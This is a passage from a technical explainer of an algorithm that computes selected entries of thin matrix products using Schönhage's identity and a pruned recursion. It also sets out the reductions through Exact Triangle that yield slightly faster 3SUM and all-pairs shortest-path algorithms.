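| i = 2 | (2 + 0)(1 + 0) = 2 | (2 + 1)(1 + 3) = 12 | (2 + 0)(2 − 3) = −2 |
| i = 3 | (3 − 1)(1 + 0) = 2 | (3 − 1)(1 + 0) = 2 | (3 + 0)(2 + 0) = 6 |

They add up to 29. The tenth product is 6·4 = 24, and the difference is 5, which is indeed 1·2 + 1·3.

The outer product, however, contains errors. P₁₁ should be x₁y₁ = 1, but it is 6. The extra 5 is the sum of the error terms x₁q̂₁₁ = 2, p̂₁₁y₁ = 1 and p̂₁₁q̂₁₁ = 2.

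Schönhage reduced the errors by multiplying all the p's and q's by a small number ε. With ε = 0.01, P₁₁ becomes 1.01·1.02 = 1.0302, which is close to the correct value. The nine products now add up to 24.0005, so the difference from the tenth is 0.0005, and dividing by ε² gives 5 again. As ε shrinks, all ten results approach their correct values. Dario Bini showed in 1980 how to make such approximate methods exact with little extra computation when they are used recursively. Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead leave ε at 1 and place zeros in the input so that the errors vanish.

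Each entry of the outer product comes from a single multiplication, while the inner product uses all ten. The method for skipping unneeded multiplications depends on this pattern.

### Many matrix products in one recursion

Schönhage's identity, like Strassen's, works on blocks. Suppose x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂ and y₃ are each lists of four numbers, and "multiplying" two lists means taking their inner product. Then the x's are the rows of a 3×4 matrix, the y's are the columns of a 4×3 matrix, and the nine products xᵢyⱼ are the entries of the matrix product.

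The two operations can also come in the opposite order. If each p and each q is a list of three numbers, the four p's can be the columns of a 3×4 matrix and the four q's the rows of a 4×3 matrix. Multiplying a matching p and q now means taking their outer product, and the four outer products again sum to the product of the two matrices.

A two-level recursion therefore contains two independent matrix products of the same shape, one for each order. It has 10² = 100 leaves, which is still worse than the 72 multiplications the direct method uses to compute both products.

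There is a choice between the inner and outer product at each of the L levels, so the recursion contains 2^L matrix products. Each outer level multiplies the number of rows and columns of the result by three, and each inner level multiplies the length of the sums by four. A product with m inner levels is therefore an N₀ × D matrix times a D × N₀ matrix, where N₀ = 3^(L−m) and the inner dimension D is 4^m. The algorithm uses only the products with exactly m inner levels. There are K of them, where K is the binomial coefficient "L choose m".

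For L = 6 and m = 2, one run computes 15 independent products of an 81×16 matrix and a 16×81 matrix. The run uses 10⁶ multiplications, while the direct method needs 15·81·81·16 = 1,574,640. The run therefore uses about ten multiplications per entry of the results instead of 16. The gap is much larger for L = 100 and m = 10, where each entry is a sum of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 products but the recursion uses only about 7.6 multiplications per entry.

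The number stays so small because of the binomial theorem. The recursion has 10^L leaves, and 10^L = (1 + 9)^L is the sum of the terms (L choose m)·9^(L−m) for m from 0 to L. Each term equals the number of result entries for that m, since there are K results with N₀² = 9^(L−m) entries each. When L = 10m, the term for m is the largest of the L + 1 terms, so it is at least 1/(L + 1) of the total. The recursion then uses at most L + 1 multiplications per entry, and L is a constant times log D. The additions increase the total by at most a factor of about L.

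### How the errors disappear

The algorithm starts a run by placing the entries of all K left matrices in one long array and those of all K right matrices in another. Each entry in the left array has a label made of L variables, one per level, with a p at the levels where that matrix product uses the inner product and an x at the others. Together, the p's identify the entry's column and the x's identify its row. Labels in the right array use q's and y's in the same way. Every matrix entry thus has exactly m inner variables in its label, and the algorithm puts a zero at every label with more or fewer.

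These zeros remove the errors. Take L = 2 and m = 1, and the matrix product with the inner product at the first level and the outer product at the second. For the entry in row 1 and column 2 of the result, the first level adds up the four matching pairs of p's and q's without error. The second level should contribute only x₁y₂, but it also produces the errors x₁q₁₂, p₁₂y₂ and p₁₂q₁₂. Each error has a p on the left or a q on the right at the second level. Since there is already a p and a q at the first level, at least one of the two labels has two inner variables, so the number stored there is zero and only the correct term is left.

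The same argument works for any L and m. For an entry of one of the K products, both labels must have an inner variable at each of the m inner levels. An error at an outer level would give at least one label another inner variable, for a total of at least m + 1, and the array has a zero there. The K results are therefore exact, even though many of the recursion's other outputs are not.

### From Coppersmith's algorithm to tiles

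This construction follows the algorithm in Coppersmith's 1982 paper that uses Schönhage's identity. Williams used the paper's other algorithm, which handles inner dimensions up to N^0.172, for the 2014 APSP record. *New algorithms and lower bounds for circuits with linear threshold gates (2014)* also relies on that algorithm. It notes that Coppersmith's bound on the number of multiplications does not immediately give a fast algorithm, because finding the right multiplications for each N could be difficult.

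The algorithm that uses Schönhage's identity takes N^(2+o(1)) operations, and the extra N^(o(1)) factor can exceed every fixed power of log N. Rectangular matrix multiplication is usually measured by an exponent, which ignores such factors. *Improved Rectangular Matrix Multiplication using Powers of the Coppersmith-Winograd Tensor (2017)* defines this exponent, ω(k), for multiplying an n × n^k matrix by an n^k × n matrix, and each of Coppersmith's algorithms achieves an exponent of 2 in its range. Most later work on thin products developed the one that uses Schönhage's identity. The extra factor does not matter for the new result either, because saving a fixed power of D outweighs it.

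One run of the recursion gives K separate products of a fixed size, but the task is a single larger product, XY. The algorithm cuts X into blocks of N₀ consecutive rows and Y into blocks of N₀ consecutive columns. XY then consists of the products of every row block with every column block. The K products in a run can have any inputs, so the same row block can appear in several of them.

Let K₀ be the square root of K, rounded down. The algorithm takes K₀ neighbouring row blocks and K₀ neighbouring column blocks and computes all K₀² products between them in one run. These products form a K₀×K₀ grid of blocks in XY, called a *tile*. For L = 6 and m = 2, K is 15 and K₀ is 3, so a tile consists of nine blocks of size 81×81. If N is 6·81 = 486, four tiles cover the whole product. Six of the 15 products in each run go unused, which eliminates the saving at this size, but the loss from rounding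 becomes negligible as K grows.

The grid also lets the algorithm reuse encoded inputs. The left input of a run depends only on its group of row blocks, and the right input only on its group of column blocks. The algorithm can therefore encode each left input once for all the tiles in a horizontal strip, and each right input once for all the tiles in a vertical strip.

Tiling limits how large D can be, because it increases only the number of rows and columns of the result and leaves the inner dimension at 4^m. When L is close to 10m, a tile has nearly 10^(10m) entries, so its sides have length about 10^(5m), and N must be at least that large for the tile to fit. Since 4^m is 10^(5m) raised to the power 0.1204, D can be at most about N^0.1204. Coppersmith reached N^0.1402 with the same identity.

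Alman and Vassilevska Williams accept the smaller range because each entry of XY is then a single output of a single run. In Coppersmith's version, each entry is a combination of many outputs, so computing one wanted entry would require all of them. The two authors had also found in earlier attempts that their technique does not carry over easily to other identities. The smaller range is enough to refute the hypotheses because the reductions need only some fixed power of N as the inner dimension.

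They also make the recursion longer than would be best for computing the whole product. The version in the second section of their paper uses L = 19m instead of L = 10m. The full product would then take about N²·D^0.2 operations, more than Coppersmith's algorithm needs. The longer recursion helps only when the algorithm can skip most of the multiplications.

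## Why few multiplications suffice when few entries are wanted

Skipping multiplications in this recursion looks unpromising at first, because a single entry of the result depends on 10^m leaves. Every entry involves an inner product at m levels, and an inner product needs all ten of Schönhage's multiplications. Computing the entry directly takes only D = 4^m multiplications. For m = 10, that is about a million multiplications, compared with ten billion leaves.

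The number of multiplications depends on how many different leaves contribute to the wanted entries, because the algorithm needs to multiply only once at each leaf. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that this number is small. Most leaves contribute to many entries, so adding up the leaves for each wanted entry separately counts the same leaves many times. When one entry in √D = 2^m is wanted, that sum averages 10^m/2^m = 5^m leaves per entry of the full product, whereas computing the wanted inner products separately averages only 2^m multiplications.

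### Encoding each band once

The algorithm must first prepare two numbers for every leaf. The left one is a signed sum of entries from a *band* of X, the group of K₀ neighbouring row blocks that belongs to a tile. The right one is a signed sum of entries from a band of column blocks of Y.

Schönhage's identity has seven left variables, seven right variables and ten multiplications. Depth k therefore has 10^k calls, each with a left array and a right array of 7^(L−k) numbers. The sum of 10^k·7^(L−k) over all depths is at most a constant times its last term, 10^L, so encoding one band takes O(10^L) additions and subtractions.

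That is more than the number of entries a run produces. The K products of a run have M = (L choose m)·9^(L−m) entries in total, which is a single term in the binomial expansion of (1+9)^L = 10^L. With the chosen length L = 19m, the encoding has about D^0.2 numbers for each of the M entries. If every tile computed its own encodings, the additions this requires would alone take longer than writing down the whole product.

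Sharing encodings among tiles solves this problem. If XY has b row bands and b column bands, it has b² tiles but needs only 2b encodings, one for each band. The work of encoding grows in proportion to N, while the size of the product grows in proportion to N², so the encoding work becomes negligible once N is a large enough power of D.

### Following the wanted entries down the tree

Once the encodings are stored, the algorithm still has to multiply at the leaves and combine the results, but it can skip some of this work. Each entry in the output of a run has a label with one symbol per level. The symbol is "inner" at m levels and a position (i, j) in the 3×3 outer product at the rest. An outer position (i, j) needs only the multiplication Pᵢⱼ. An inner symbol needs all nine Pᵢⱼ and the tenth multiplication, called P₀ here.

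The pruned recursion starts at the root with a list of the labels of all wanted entries in one tile. Each call then does the following:

1. It reads the first symbol of every label on its list and removes it. If the symbol was a position (i, j), it passes the rest of the label to the branch Pᵢⱼ. If the symbol was inner, it passes the rest to all ten branches.
2. When two labels on a branch's list have become identical, it keeps only one copy.
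3. It calls the branches whose lists are not empty and skips the others.
4. It combines the answers, copying a single result for an outer position and adding ten results for an inner symbol.

At a leaf, the algorithm looks up the two encoded numbers and multiplies them.

For example, take two levels with one of them inner, so that the full tree has 100 leaves. Suppose the wanted entries are A, with the label "inner, (1, 2)", and B, with the label "(3, 1), inner". Each needs ten leaves on its own. At the first level, A needs all ten branches and B needs only P₃₁. In the nine branches that only A needs, the recursion makes a single call, to P₁₂. In the branch P₃₁ it makes all ten calls, and the one to P₁₂ serves both entries. The recursion therefore visits 19 leaves instead of 20 and skips the other 81.

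Two entries of the same matrix product can't share a leaf. Their labels have the same inner levels, so they differ at some outer level, where the entries need different multiplications. Leaves are therefore shared only between the K separate products in a run, which is one reason to use a recursion that computes so many products together.

Besides the pruning of fast Fourier transforms, the paper names trimmed Möbius inversion as a relative of this recursion. *Trimmed Moebius Inversion and Graphs of Bounded Degree* (Björklund, Husfeldt, Kaski and colleagues, 2008) studies transforms that combine values attached to sets, such as the zeta transform, which adds up the values of all subsets of each set. A non-zero input value can affect only the sets that contain its own set, so the algorithm skips every set that contains no set with a non-zero value. The new algorithm instead determines what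 to skip by working backwards from the wanted outputs. The sparse evaluation method in *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (Alman and Li, 2025) resembles the new recursion with inputs and outputs exchanged.

### Private leaves and shared leaves

A leaf is a sequence of L choices, each one of the ten multiplications. It contributes to an entry if it has the prescribed choice at every outer level of the entry's label. Its choices at the inner levels can be anything.

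One of the 10^m leaves that contribute to an entry has P₀ at all m inner levels. This is the entry's *private leaf*, and no other entry uses it. An entry with different inner levels requires one of the Pᵢⱼ at some level where this leaf has P₀. An entry with the same inner levels but a different outer position requires a different Pᵢⱼ there.

A leaf has *order* d if it chooses P₀ at exactly m − d levels. The private leaf has order 0, and the other leaves that contribute to the same entry have orders from 1 to m. The paper's small case has L = 6 and m = 2. The following leaves all contribute to an entry whose inner levels are 2 and 5:

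| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private leaf | P₁₃ | P₀ | P₂₁ | P₃₃ | P₀ | P₁₂ |
| A leaf of order 1 | P₁₃ | P₂₂ | P₂₁ | P₃₃ | P₀ | P₁₂ |
| A leaf of order 2 | P₁₃ | P₂₂ | P₂₁ | P₃₃ | P₃₁ | P₁₂ |

To obtain a leaf of order d from the private leaf, one picks d of the m inner levels and replaces P₀ at each of them by one of the nine other multiplications. The number of leaves of order d that contribute to a given entry is therefore

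α_d = (m choose d)·9^d.

In the example, this gives 1 + 18 + 81 = 100 leaves per entry, which is 10^m as expected.

The number of leaves of order d in the whole tree is

β_d = (L choose m−d)·9^(L−m+d),

because such a leaf has P₀ at m − d of the L levels and one of nine multiplications at each of the others. For d = 0 this equals M, since every entry has exactly one private leaf.

Leaves of higher order contribute to more entries. An entry that uses a leaf must have an inner level wherever the leaf has P₀. That fixes m − d of the entry's inner levels, and the other d can be any of the remaining L − m + d levels. Each choice determines one entry, so a leaf of order d contributes to (L−m+d choose d) entries. For instance, the order-1 leaf in the table has P₀ only at level 5, so it contributes to the five entries whose other inner level is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6.

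Counting in two ways the pairs of an entry and one of its order-1 leaves confirms the formulas. In the example, each of the M = 15·9⁴ = 98,415 entries has 18 order-1 leaves, which gives 1,771,470 pairs. Each of the β₁ = 6·9⁵ = 354,294 order-1 leaves belongs to five entries, which gives the same total.

### A longer recursion makes shared leaves scarce

In this small case, however, sharing saves nothing. There are 98,415 leaves of order 0, 354,294 of order 1 and 531,441 of order 2, for a total of ten leaves per entry. The numbers grow with the order because each entry needs 18 leaves of order 1, while each of those leaves is shared by only five entries.

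The remedy is to add outer levels. This leaves α_d unchanged, since α_d depends only on m, but it increases the number of entries that share each leaf. With m = 2 and L = 38, the comparison is:

| Order | Leaves per entry | Entries per leaf, L = 6 | All leaves as a multiple of M, L = 6 | Entries per leaf, L = 38 | All leaves as a multiple of M, L = 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
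| 1 | 18 | 5 | 3.6 | 37 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 81 | 15 | 5.4 | 703 | 0.12 |

At the greater length, leaves of higher order are scarcer than private ones. In general, the ratio of β_d to β_(d−1) is 9(m−d+1)/(L−m+d). For L = 19m this is at most 9m/(18m + 1), which is less than 1/2, so

β_d ≤ M/2^d.

All orders together then have fewer than 2M leaves, even if every entry of the tile is wanted. The full tree has many more leaves, but the rest use P₀ at more than m levels and don't contribute to any entry the algorithm reads.

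An unpruned run would take the least work at a length of about L = 10m. At that length, the ratio for small orders is close to 1, so the β_d barely fall at first and the count gives no saving. Any length that exceeds 10m by a constant factor works, and 19m is the shortest for which the ratio is always below one half.

The drawback is a much larger matrix. Both recursions in the table have an inner dimension D of 16, but the blocks have 3^(L−m) rows and columns, which is 81 for L = 6 and about 1.5 × 10^17 for L = 38.

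### Counting the leaves that a sparse set needs

Suppose now that u entries of a tile are wanted. There are two ways to limit how many leaves of order d they need. Each wanted entry needs α_d of them, so together they need at most u·α_d. They also can't need more than the β_d leaves that exist. The number of leaves visited is therefore at most

the sum of min(u·α_d, β_d) for d from 0 to m.

Neither limit depends on which entries are wanted. The per-entry limit is better for low orders, where each entry needs few leaves. At high orders each entry needs many leaves, but the entries share nearly all of them, so the limit on the total is better. This is Lemma 11 of the paper. The shorter proof in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) relies on the same comparison.

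To get a simple formula, Alman and Vassilevska Williams switch from one limit to the other at d = m/9. For orders above m/9, they count every leaf. Since β_d is at most M/2^d, the total is less than 2M/2^(m/9).

For the orders up to m/9, they need to bound u times the sum of (m choose d)·9^d. They write 9^d as 72^d/8^d, which is at most 72^(m/9)/8^d in this range. The sum of (m choose d)/8^d over all d from 0 to m is (1 + 1/8)^m by the binomial theorem. The low orders therefore contribute at most

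u·72^(m/9)·(9/8)^m = u·(72·(9/8)⁹)^(m/9).

The number in the outer brackets is about 207.8, which is less than 256 = 2⁸. The contribution is thus less than u·2^(8m/9), or u·2^m/2^(m/9). Adding the two parts shows that the algorithm visits at most

(2^m·u + 2M)/2^(m/9)

leaves. When one entry in √D is wanted, u is M/2^m and the bound becomes 3M/2^(m/9). Since D = 4^m, the divisor 2^(m/9) is D^(1/18).

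### How large the matrices must be

Because of the factor of 3, the bound 3M/2^(m/9) is below M only when m is at least 15. At m = 15, D is about a billion. At m = 18, the bound is three quarters of M, D is about 7 × 10^10, and N must be at least D^18, which is about 10^195.

The sum of the smaller limits is well below this simplified bound. For m = 18 and L = 342, with one entry in √D = 262,144 wanted, the limits are as follows:

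| Order | Limit from wanted entries, as a multiple of M | All leaves of this order, as a multiple of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000004 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 77 | 0.042 |
| 5 to 18 | 3.8 trillion | 0.025 |

Switching at m/9 = 2 happens to give the smaller number in every row. The first three orders contribute 0.048 and the others 0.170, so the wanted entries need at most about 0.22M leaves. The per-entry limits alone would have given 5^18 (3.8 trillion) leaves per entry, the figure in the original objection.

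By this sharper count, the number of leaves is below M even for m = 2, where the three orders contribute 0.25, 0.49 and 0.12. The algorithm can still need more operations than there are entries, because it also has to handle the lists of labels. The proof allows a constant times L² operations per leaf for this. If the constant were 1, the simplified bound would first drop below one operation per entry at m = 233, when N has more than 2,500 digits.

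### Adding up the running time

The factor of L² comes from the work inside the tree. Most analyses of fast matrix multiplication count only multiplications, because in a full tree the number of calls multiplies at every level and the leaves account for most of the work. A pruned tree need not grow this way. For example, if the wanted labels begin with the same outer symbols, the recursion goes through a chain of calls with one branch each.

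The lists are still short enough. Any label on a list can be extended to a leaf by choosing P₀ at its remaining inner levels and the prescribed multiplication at its remaining outer levels. The recursion visits that leaf, and different labels at the same depth lead to different leaves, so the lists at each depth contain at most as many labels as there are visited leaves. There are L + 1 depths, and handling a label takes O(L) operations because it has up to L symbols, so the total is O(L²) operations per visited leaf.

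Alman and Vassilevska Williams then add up the leaf bound over all tiles. Every wanted position lies in exactly one tile, so the values of u add up to at most N²/2^m. The values of M add up to at most 4N². This is a little more than the size of the product because some of the K products in each run may go unused. So the total number of leaves is at most a constant times N²/2^(m/9).

The bound grows in proportion to u, so only the total number of wanted entries matters, not how they are spread across the tiles. They can fill some tiles completely and leave others empty, and the empty tiles are skipped.

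The condition N ≥ D^18 ensures two things:

- **A tile fits into the product.** Its side is at most K·3^(L−m), which is at most (19e·3^18)^m, where e ≈ 2.718. The number in brackets is about 2.0 × 10^10, less than 4^18 ≈ 6.9 × 10^10. Since D^18 is (4^18)^m, padding the matrices to a whole number of tiles at most doubles N.
- **The encodings are cheap enough.** There are at most 2N/3^(L−m) of them, at O(10^L) operations each. For the total to stay within O(N²/2^(m/9)), N must be at least 10^L·2^(m/9)/3^(L−m). With L = 19m this is the m-th power of about 2.8 × 10^10, which is again below D^18.

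The numbers also stay small. Each encoded number combines at most 7^L input entries, and each output is a sum of at most 10^L products. Both 7^L and 10^L are at most N², so every integer has O(log N) bits and fits in a constant number of machine words.

Multiplying the number of leaves by L² gives Theorem 5 of the paper. If D is a power of four, N ≥ D^18 and at most N²/√D entries are wanted, the algorithm computes them in O(N² log² D/D^(1/18)) time. The exponent 1/18 is about 0.056, slightly less than the 0.063 that the data structure achieves. Since D can be a fixed power of N, the factor D^(1/18) is also a fixed power of N and outweighs the factor log² D.

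### What the proof needs from Schönhage's identity

An identity that multiplies matrices with few multiplications does not necessarily suit this method. The count relies on each position of the outer product needing only one multiplication, so that only the m inner levels increase the number of leaves an entry needs, however many outer levels the recursion has. It also relies on P₀, which only the inner product uses. Without P₀ there would be no private leaves, and no way to sort the other leaves by how many entries share them.

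Strassen's identity lacks the first of these properties. Each entry of its 2×2 result combines at least two of the seven products. After L levels, an entry needs at least 2^L leaves, as many as the multiplications in its inner product. The tree also has 7^L leaves for 4^L entries, so the number of leaves per entry grows with L.

Each wanted entry is a single output of a single run because of two further properties. First, zeros in the input can remove the error terms. Second, the inner and outer products share no variables, so the K matrix products in a run can have independent inputs.

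Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried identities without success, including those of Coppersmith and Winograd, which underlie the bounds on ω current when the paper appeared. The paper asks whether other identities can be used and, if not, why.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions*, found one that can. It is also due to Schönhage and was the basis of the first algorithm in Coppersmith's 1982 paper. It computes a 2×2 outer product and an inner product of length two with five multiplications, one private to the inner product and one for each outer position, so leaves can again be sorted by order. The recursion needs only slightly more than 5m levels, instead of 10m, for the number of shared leaves to fall, and the method then works for D up to about N^0.172 instead of N^0.120.

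However, one of this identity's variables belongs to both the inner and the outer product. A label that repeats this variable at every level would refer to an entry of every right-hand matrix in the run, so those matrices can't be chosen independently. Coppersmith's workaround makes each entry of the result a combination of many outputs, and Majdoddin expects that a sparse set of entries would then need almost all of the outputs. The new version instead relabels the inputs and combines each recursion with a mirrored copy in which left and right are exchanged. Every wanted entry is then a sum of 2m + 1 outputs, which is few enough for pruning to work.

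The shared variable is unavoidable at this size. Majdoddin proves that if an exact identity with five multiplications has the same pattern, harmless errors and no shared variables, its inner product has length at most one. Most other identities in the class the paper examines give no saving. This conclusion rests partly on proofs and partly on numerical calculations.

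## From chosen matrix entries to 3SUM and shortest paths

The matrix algorithm counts common neighbours in an unweighted graph, whereas 3SUM and APSP involve adding numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams connect the algorithm to both problems through Exact Triangle, the problem of deciding whether a weighted graph has a triangle whose edge weights sum to zero.

In the problem's standard form, the graph has three parts A, B and C with n vertices each. Every two vertices from different parts share an edge, and every edge has an integer weight. One can convert any other graph to this form by making three copies of its vertices and giving each missing edge a weight too large for two other edges to cancel. Trying every triangle takes about n³ steps. According to *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks* (2026), nobody had reported any improvement on this before that paper.

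### Two routes to Exact Triangle

The reductions form this chain:

```
3SUM → Convolution-3SUM ──┐
                          ├──→ Exact Triangle → Lopsided All-Edges Sparse Triangle
APSP → min-plus product ──┘
```

The problem on the right is to decide, for each listed pair of outer vertices, whether they share a neighbour in a small middle part. This is the matrix algorithm's task in graph form.

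Convolution-3SUM is a version of 3SUM in which the task is to decide, given numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, whether xᵢ + xⱼ = xᵢ₊ⱼ for some i and j. Pătrașcu reduced 3SUM to this problem in 2010, using a random hash function to assign the numbers to positions. Chan and He found a deterministic reduction in 2020. Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams had already shown how to turn Convolution-3SUM into about √n instances of Exact Triangle with about √n vertices per part.

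One can do this by writing each position as a two-digit number in base q, where q = √n. For each possible first digit s of i, there is one graph with three kinds of vertices: the first digits j₁ of j, the second digits j₀ of j, and the possible sums t of the second digits of i and j. Any two vertices of different kinds then determine one position:

- j₁ and j₀ determine j, and their edge has weight xⱼ.
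- j₀ and t determine the second digit of i, which is t − j₀. Since the first digit is s, they determine i, and their edge has weight xᵢ.
- j₁ and t determine i + j, which is (s + j₁)·q + t, and their edge has weight −xᵢ₊ⱼ.

In base 10, for example, i = 47 and j = 25 correspond to the triangle with j₁ = 2, j₀ = 5 and t = 12 in the graph for s = 4. Here i + j = (4 + 2)·10 + 12 = 72, so the triangle's weights sum to zero exactly when x₄₇ + x₂₅ = x₇₂.

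The argument for APSP starts with the min-plus product of matrices A and B, whose entry at (i, j) is the smallest value of A[i,k] + B[k,j] over all k. An algorithm can find all n² entries at once by binary search. It keeps a guess C[i,j] for each entry and repeatedly checks, for every pair (i, j), whether some k gives a sum below the guess. In a graph with edge weights A[i,k], B[k,j] and −C[i,j], such a k completes a triangle with negative total weight. Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed how to replace the search for a negative triangle with searches for zero-weight triangles, where the number of searches is at most a power of log n.

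The binary search needs a separate answer for each of the n² pairs, but Exact Triangle gives only one yes-or-no answer for the whole graph. The reduction therefore splits each part into n^(2/3) groups of n^(1/3) vertices, which gives n² ways of choosing one group from each part. For each choice, it searches the small graph on those three groups. If it finds a triangle, it records the answer for that triangle's pair (i, j), deletes the edge between i and j, and searches the same groups again. If it finds none, it moves on to the next choice. Each search therefore settles a pair or completes a choice of groups, so there are at most 2n² searches.

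The 2016 reduction by Kopelowitz, Pettie and Porat is a shortcut for 3SUM that avoids Exact Triangle. Fischer, Kaliciak and Polak made it deterministic. Karingula and Lovett's simplified proof uses the deterministic version for 3SUM and goes through Exact Triangle only for APSP.

### Replacing weights by labels

The remaining step must turn a question about weights into one about common neighbours. The write-up's version replaces each weight with its remainder modulo a small prime p.

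Suppose that p = 5 and that the edge between a and b has weight 7. A vertex c completes a zero triangle exactly when w(a,c) + 7 = −w(b,c), where w stands for the weight of an edge. The reduction compares only the remainders of the two sides, which serve as *labels*. For three vertices of C, the result could be:

| Vertex | Weight to a | Weight to b | Total of the triangle | Label from a | Label from b |
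|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | −3 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| c₂ | −3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| c₃ | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

The weights 7, −3 and −4 sum to zero, so c₁ completes a true zero triangle, and its two labels agree. The labels also agree for c₂, but the weights 7, −3 and 1 sum to 5, a nonzero multiple of 5, so c₂ is a *false positive*. The labels differ for c₃, which proves that its weights do not sum to zero.

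The reduction turns this into an unweighted graph by replacing each c with five middle vertices, one for each possible label. It joins a to the copy of c with a's label for c, and b to the copy with b's label for c. So a and b have a common neighbour exactly when their labels agree for some c. In the example, a and b have two common neighbours, the copies of c₁ and c₂ with label 4.

The label from a also depends on the weight between a and b, so replacing b with another vertex would change it. To keep the label fixed, the reduction groups all pairs (a, b) by the remainder of their weight and builds separate graphs for each remainder. The pair in the example belongs to the graphs for remainder 2, along with every other pair whose weight is 2 more than a multiple of 5.

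The sizes fit the matrix algorithm, which allows D middle vertices and n²/√D wanted pairs. The prime p lies between √D/2 and √D, and each graph includes only a piece of C with at most about √D vertices, so there are at most D combinations of a vertex and a label. The n² pairs fall into p groups, which have between n²/√D and 2n²/√D pairs on average. The reduction cuts larger groups into chunks of at most n²/√D pairs.

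When the matrix algorithm finds that a pair (a, b) has a common neighbour in a piece, the reduction scans the vertices c of that piece and adds up the original weights. It stops if it finds a zero triangle. If the scan fails, the piece must contain a false positive for that pair. Each scan covers a different combination of pair and piece, so there can't be more failed scans than false positives. The labels of a zero triangle always agree, so the reduction never misses one, and because it checks the original weights, it never reports a triangle whose weights don't sum to zero.

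### Choosing the prime without random numbers

The running time depends on how many false positives the prime produces. The reduction tests every prime between √D/2 and √D and uses the one that produces the fewest, although a random prime would usually do well.

For each candidate prime p, the reduction counts the triangles whose total is a multiple of p. Every count includes all the true zero triangles, so the prime with the smallest count has the fewest false positives. If D = 64, the candidates are 5 and 7. The totals in the example are 0, 5 and 11. Two of these are multiples of 5, but only 0 is a multiple of 7, so the reduction would choose 7 and avoid the false positive.

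Checking all n³ triangles one by one would take too long, so the reduction gets the count from a product of two matrices whose entries are powers of x. The exponents are the remainders of the weights modulo p, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For p = 5, the weights −3 and −4 have remainders 2 and 1, so c₁ contributes x²·x = x³. Likewise, c₂ contributes x²·x = x³ and c₃ contributes x·x³ = x⁴, so the entry for a and b is 2x³ + x⁴. The weight between a and b is 7, so a triangle's total is a multiple of 5 when its other two weights add up to a number with remainder 3. The coefficient of x³ is 2, which counts the one true triangle and the one false positive.

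There are fewer than √D primes to test, and D is a tiny power of n, so all these products together take less than n^2.9 steps even with Strassen's algorithm. This is well below the final running time, so the new bounds on the exponent of matrix multiplication would not help here.

The best prime gives few false positives because a nonzero total of polynomial size has only a constant number of prime factors in the range when D is a fixed power of n. For weights up to n² and D = n^(1/18), that number is at most about 72 once n is very large. The number of primes in the range grows almost as fast as √D, so the average prime has at most about n³·log n/√D false positives, and the best prime has no more than the average.

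In 2020, Vassilevska Williams and Xu used random choices for this step. They multiplied every weight by a random number, gave every vertex v a random number y_v, and added y_u − y_v to the weight of the edge from u to v, all modulo a large prime. The added numbers cancel around a triangle, so zero triangles still sum to zero. Their method listed triangles edge by edge, so it needed the randomness to ensure that no single edge had too many false positives. The scans described above need only a bound on the total number of false positives, which one well-chosen prime provides.

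Chan and Xu's deterministic reduction of 2024 has no false positives. It groups the pairs (a, b) by a reference vertex k for which the total of the triangle a, b, k is already known, and compares exact differences of weights. But these differences can take far more values than remainders modulo a small prime, so the middle part is too large for the new algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams took the pairs of vertices and labels and the final scan from that reduction. The idea of choosing the prime by counting false positives comes from Fischer, Kaliciak and Polak, who used it for 3SUM and counted with the fast Fourier transform.

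### How the exponents come out

With pieces of √D vertices, this reduction would save nothing, because there could be n³·log n/√D failed scans of √D steps each, for a total of n³·log n steps. Making the pieces smaller by a factor of g reduces the scans to about n³/g steps, ignoring logarithms, but raises the number of graphs from about n to about n·g.

The matrix algorithm from the previous section takes about n²/D^(1/18) steps per graph, so all the graphs together take n³·g/D^(1/18). With a larger g, the scans take less time and the matrix work takes more. Both take n³/D^(1/36) when g = D^(1/36). The algorithm allows D to be at most n^(1/18), which makes D^(1/36) equal to n^(1/648). Exact Triangle therefore takes about n^(3−1/648) time.

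This balance loses half of the matrix algorithm's saving. The reduction itself saves nothing. In each graph, a vertex a has one neighbour for each c in the piece, or about √D/g in total. Checking these neighbours directly for all n²/√D pairs takes n²/g steps per graph and n³ steps for all n·g graphs, the same as trying every triangle.

The sharper form of the matrix theorem saves a factor of D^0.063 per graph. Half of 0.063, divided by 18, is 0.00175, which gives n^2.99825 for Exact Triangle. The other two exponents follow from the reductions described above:

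- **3SUM keeps half of this saving.** About √n graphs with √n vertices per part take √n·(√n)^(3−0.00175) steps, which is n^(2−0.000875).
- **APSP keeps a third.** About n² searches with n^(1/3) vertices per part take n²·(n^(1/3))^(3−0.00175) steps, which is about n^(3−0.00058).

| Problem | With the saving D^(1/18) | With the saving D^0.063 | Share of the matrix saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Triangle | n^2.99846 | n^2.9983 | 1/2 |
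| 3SUM | n^1.99923 | n^1.9992 | 1/4 |
| APSP | n^2.99949 | n^2.99942 | 1/6 |

The abstract of the paper rounds the exponent for APSP up to 2.9995.

For 3SUM, the new algorithm improves on n² by a factor of n^0.0008. Since 1/0.0008 is 1,250, this factor reaches 2 only when n is 2^1250, a number with 377 digits. For APSP, using the rounded exponent, the improvement reaches a factor of 2 only at 2^2000 vertices.

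### Better exponents

The quick improvement for APSP mentioned earlier, to n^2.9983, comes from a small change to the scans, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams sketch in a footnote. The algorithm stops scanning a pair only when it has found a zero triangle for that pair, instead of stopping entirely at the first zero triangle. This gives an answer for every pair without significantly increasing the running time, so the algorithm doesn't need to split the graph into groups of n^(1/3) vertices. A better way of splitting would not have been enough, because Sheffield, Vassilevska Williams and Xi proved that a reduction from answering for every pair to a yes-or-no algorithm must lose this much speed if it works for every possible relation between the three weights.

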